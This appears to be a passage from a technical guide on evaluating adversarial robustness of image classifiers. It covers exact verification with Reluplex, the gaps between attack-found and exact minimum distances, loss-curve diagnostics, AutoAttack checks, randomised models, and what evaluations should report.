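$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge s, \qquad t \le u\,a, \qquad t \le s - l(1-a)$$

With $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $t = 0$, and the second then requires $s \le 0$. With $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $t = s$. The solver splits the problem by fixing some of these variables, and discards a group of combinations when a linear bound shows that the group can't contain an adversarial point closer than the best one found so far. Once every combination has been checked or discarded, the best point found is the true minimum. Gradient masking doesn't affect this result, because the solver doesn't follow the gradient of a surrogate loss.

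Reluplex is an SMT solver for ReLU networks, which means it checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. Given a distance, it either returns an adversarial point within that distance or proves that none exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) combined Reluplex with bisection. The search started with the interval from 0 to the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, and kept halving it until it was narrower than 0.001. The PGD bisection described earlier raised the lower end whenever an attack failed, so a single attack that missed an existing adversarial point could spoil the result. The Reluplex search avoids this problem because it raises the lower end only after proving that no adversarial point exists within that distance.

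Exact solvers become too slow as networks grow. The network in this experiment had 72 ReLUs in three hidden layers of 24, which allow about $5 \times 10^{21}$ combinations of signs. The solver can rule out most of them together, but many searches still timed out. Measuring $\ell_1$ distances made the search harder, because the encoding needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues put the limit for exact verification at a few hundred nodes. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, later work, including *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), made the search for exact minimum distances more efficient.

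No solver is likely to remove the limit altogether. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial point within a given radius is NP-complete. A ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, so a method that was fast for every network would also quickly decide whether any formula can be made true. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be much easier.

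### How far attacks fell from the exact minimum

Carlini and colleagues took ten MNIST images and looked for the nearest point in each of the nine wrong classes, which gives 90 searches per network and norm. They did this for an ordinary network and for an adversarially trained copy. The table includes only the searches that finished:

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean distance, Carlini-Wagner | Mean exact distance | Average improvement per search |
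|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six searches are too few to say much about the third row. In the last row, the mean distance falls by only 1.2%, although the average improvement is 6.3%. The largest relative errors must therefore be on inputs with small distances, which contribute little to the mean. A reported mean distance would be about 1% off here, but the distance for any one input could be much less accurate.

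The finished searches probably aren't typical either. On the ordinary network under $\ell_\infty$, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver tended to finish when the adversarial point was close. The true gap for the unfinished searches is unknown.

In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. When the gap was large for one target class, it was often large for the others too. For an image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller. Carlini and colleagues found that in the most extreme cases, gradient descent at first led away from the nearest adversarial point for most of the target classes, so trying the classes one by one would not have fixed the problem.

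They also tried different starting points. Gradient descent reached the exact solution after a small first step towards it, but random first steps did not help significantly. They give no figures for this test, and Carlini and Wagner's attack may respond to random starts differently from PGD. Still, the test is direct evidence that restarts can miss a closer point, because the solver had proved that it existed.

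Comparisons between models can be accurate despite such errors. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks under $\ell_\infty$, adversarial training raised the exact mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone gave 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. It overestimated both distances by a similar proportion, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. They would not have cancelled if one model had masked its gradients.

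Using several attacks seems to reduce the gap. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven attacks with exact distances on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The attack distances also predicted the exact ones with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks differ from those in the 2017 study, so the better result may not be due only to the larger pool.

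An error of a few percent in distance can still change the robust accuracy reported at a fixed radius. Suppose every measured distance is 4.65% too large. An image with a measured distance of 8.37 brightness levels then has a true distance of 8.00, so a test at radius 8/255 wrongly counts images measured between 8.00 and 8.37 as robust. If the measured curve falls by five points per brightness level in that range, the reported robust accuracy is 1.9 points too high.

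On large networks, evaluators usually have to compare attacks with each other. The Attack Optimality Index does this, but it can't reveal an adversarial point that every attack in the pool misses. A partial remedy that takes little compute is to try the attack on a small network first. Marro and Lombardi released their exact and approximate adversarial examples as the UG100 dataset, so anyone can run an attack on the same inputs and measure its gap. A large gap probably means a bug or a bad schedule, though an attack that does well on a small network may still do poorly on a larger one.

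### Reading the loss during a run

The attack already computes the loss at every iteration, so plotting it requires no extra loss calculations. Plotting the loss for some individual images as well as the average is helpful, because the average can look smooth when the individual losses oscillate out of step with one another.

| Pattern | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still rising at the last step | The run is too short or the steps are too small | More steps or a longer first step |
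| The loss swings by the same amount until the end | The steps are too long | A shrinking schedule |
| The loss is flat from the start and most gradient entries are zero | Rounding or gradient masking | A different loss, or smaller logits |
| Runs on the same image level off at very different heights | Many poor local maxima | A different loss, longer early steps or more starts |
| The loss peaks and then falls, and the attack returns the last point | A fault in how the attack keeps its results | Saving the best point of the run |

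The third pattern appeared in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, whose logits were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel. APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%, while targeted APGD with DLR lowered it to 41.16%. Ordinary PGD became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000.

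A loss curve that rises steadily and levels off doesn't prove much. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the loss does this at the wrong edge.

### Changing the loss, the attack or the radius

The simplest way to test for a problem with an attack's loss is to run the same attack with a second loss. A CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues had 93.52% clean accuracy and 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy. Targeted APGD with DLR reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. Switching to a targeted attack can't explain much of this difference, because untargeted APGD with DLR and five random starts reduced accuracy to 0.49%.

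No component of AutoAttack is reliable on its own. For each one, Croce and Hein found the model on which it fell furthest behind the best single attack. The largest shortfall was under 12 points for targeted APGD with DLR, but 59 points for targeted FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

An attack that doesn't use gradients can test whether the gradients are useful. It has less information than a gradient-based attack, so it should normally do worse. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Square Attack reduced the robust accuracy of the model by Pang and colleagues to 35.82%, nearly 54 points lower than APGD with cross-entropy did, and that gap alone would have been enough to suggest a problem with the gradients.

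AutoAttack now does this check automatically. Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based components. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack lowered it by more than ten points. They then gave Square Attack 30 random restarts, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. This drop justified both the warning and the extra computation, though the restarted attack was the one that didn't depend on the model's broken gradients.

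The absence of a warning is weaker evidence. On the CIFAR-10 model from Carmon and colleagues, Square Attack alone left robust accuracy at 66.63%, about seven points higher than targeted APGD did. Because Square Attack missed so many adversarial points that were already known, its failure to find new ones doesn't show that few remain.

Running the attack at a larger radius provides a test with a known answer. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The model gives that square one label, so the attacker can cause an error on every image whose correct label is different. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, true robust accuracy at this radius can't exceed 10%. If the model still has 25% accuracy under the attack, the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least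 15% of the test set. At a radius of 1, the attack should succeed on every image unless the model always predicts the same class. The attacks on paper-ballot classifiers described earlier failed this test.

True robust accuracy also can't rise with the radius, because a larger region contains every point of a smaller one. If accuracy under an attack is 52% at 8/255 and 54% at 10/255, the attack has failed on at least 2% of the test inputs at the larger radius, despite having broken them at the smaller one. One possible cause is an absolute step size that suits only the smaller radius.

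An attack can pass both tests and still perform poorly at the radius that matters. Adversarial points are usually easy to hit at a radius of 0.5, but there may be only a small pocket of them at 8/255.

### Randomised models and lucky errors

On a randomised model, best-of-many scoring counts random errors as successful attacks, and it counts more of them the more often the attack checks the predicted label. Suppose a model gets a certain image wrong 0.1% of the time, whatever the perturbation. If an attack makes 50 runs of 100 steps and checks only the final point of each run, it has a 4.9% chance of recording a success. If it checks after every step, it makes 5,000 checks and the chance rises to 99.3%.

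Lucky errors may account for part of the steep restart curve of ME-Net, the randomised defence discussed earlier, but that doesn't mean ME-Net was more robust than the attacks suggested. Croce and Hein attacked an adversarially trained ME-Net with a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%. They used averaged gradients and averaged the results over five evaluations, so one lucky error could not count as a full success. Their attack reduced robust accuracy to 26.3% on 1,000 images. An evaluation with ordinary gradients and many restarts can therefore both count false successes and miss real ones.

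One remedy is to use the fixed set of noise vectors mentioned in the first section, which makes the model deterministic. However, the attack may then find a perturbation that works only for those vectors. If the model will use fresh noise in practice, the final perturbation also needs to be tested with fresh noise.

Another remedy is to average or vote over many draws. The model in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* takes a majority vote over 100 noise vectors. Its robust accuracy was 54.61% after one PGD run and 54.57% after ten, so lucky errors can have had little effect. Yang and colleagues found that voting over ten random masks with ME-Net raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 3.9 points against a 40-step attack, but by only 1.4 points against a 1,000-step attack. Voting changes the classifier as well as the measurement, so the result applies only to a model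 that will also vote in use.

An attack that averages over a few draws and then picks the best of many averages can overestimate the error rate. Suppose a model gets an image wrong 10% of the time under any perturbation, and an attack makes 50 runs and evaluates each final point five times. There is a 98.6% chance that at least one of the 50 points fools the model two or more times, for a measured error rate of at least 40%. A hundred fresh evaluations of that point would give a rate near 10%. The attacker should therefore choose the perturbation with one set of draws and score it with another.

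Averaging the loss can also hide a weakness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, study models that pick one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. For example, a model might pick with equal probability between two linear classifiers on a two-dimensional input, where the first errs when $x_1 > 0.9$ and the second when $x_2 > 0.9$. If the input is at the origin and the attack can move it an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 1, moving it to $(1, 0)$ makes the first classifier err and halves the model's accuracy.

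If the classifiers' logits are $0.9 - x_1$ and $0.9 - x_2$, PGD on the average loss moves toward $(0.71, 0.71)$, where the average cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0.60, compared with 0.54 at $(1, 0)$. Both classifiers are still right at $(0.71, 0.71)$. Random restarts don't help, because the average loss has no other local maximum in the allowed region.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that PGD on the expected loss can miss an existing adversarial perturbation. Their attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if the model's average accuracy doesn't rise. A random choice between two CIFAR-10 networks had seemed much more robust than a single adversarially trained network under PGD, but was less robust than that network under ARC.

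Croce and colleagues exclude randomised models from their benchmark, partly because the predicted label can change between runs, so robust accuracy no longer has the same definition. Anyone reporting results on such a model has to state whether a successful attack means one error, a majority of errors or a drop in average accuracy.

### What to report

Readers can't judge a robust accuracy or a distance without knowing how the attacker searched. The middle column shows invented entries for a PGD attack:

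| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255, pixels clipped to $[0,1]$ | Missing clips can produce invalid successes |
| Surrogate loss | Margin loss, untargeted | Changing the loss can matter more than adding restarts |
| Step-size schedule | Sign steps of $\epsilon/2$, halved after steps 50 and 75 | "Decaying" could mean almost anything |
| Steps | 100 per run, two queries each | Ten short runs and one long run can cost the same |
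| Restarts | 20 runs in total | Some papers don't count the first run |
| Starting distribution | Run 1 from the original image, the others from uniform noise in the allowed region | Uniform starts and ODI starts can lead to different results |
| Selection rule | Best point over all steps and runs, chosen separately for each image | Averages over runs and last points both understate the attack |
| Restart curve | Robust accuracy after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 runs | Shows whether this attack was still finding new points |

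Published comparisons have had problems with the selection rule. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, averaged performance over several attacks instead of using the worst case.

The restart curve needs no extra runs if the attacker makes every run on every image and records which ones succeeded. Simply adding the runs in order gives a curve that depends on the order. To remove this effect, count the successful runs for each image. If $s$ of $R$ runs broke it, the chance that a random choice of $r$ runs includes a success is

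$$1 - \binom{R-s}{r} \Big/ \binom{R}{r}$$

Averaging this value over all images gives the expected success rate after $r$ runs. For example, if one of 20 runs broke an image, that image counts as half a success after ten runs.

The same counts can be used to estimate how many images only the last run broke. Suppose that for 40 images, exactly one of the 20 runs succeeded. Each of those successes was equally likely to come from any run, so on average two came from the last one. Another run should break slightly fewer than two new images. For this estimate, the attacker has to complete all 20 runs on each image, even after one succeeds, but a random sample of a few hundred images may be enough.

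For a minimum-norm attack, the attacker should report the whole robustness-perturbation curve after different numbers of runs, not just the median distance. Publishing the distance each run finds for each image lets others draw these curves, pool the results with another attack's, and compare the distances with the exact minimum if a solver finds it.
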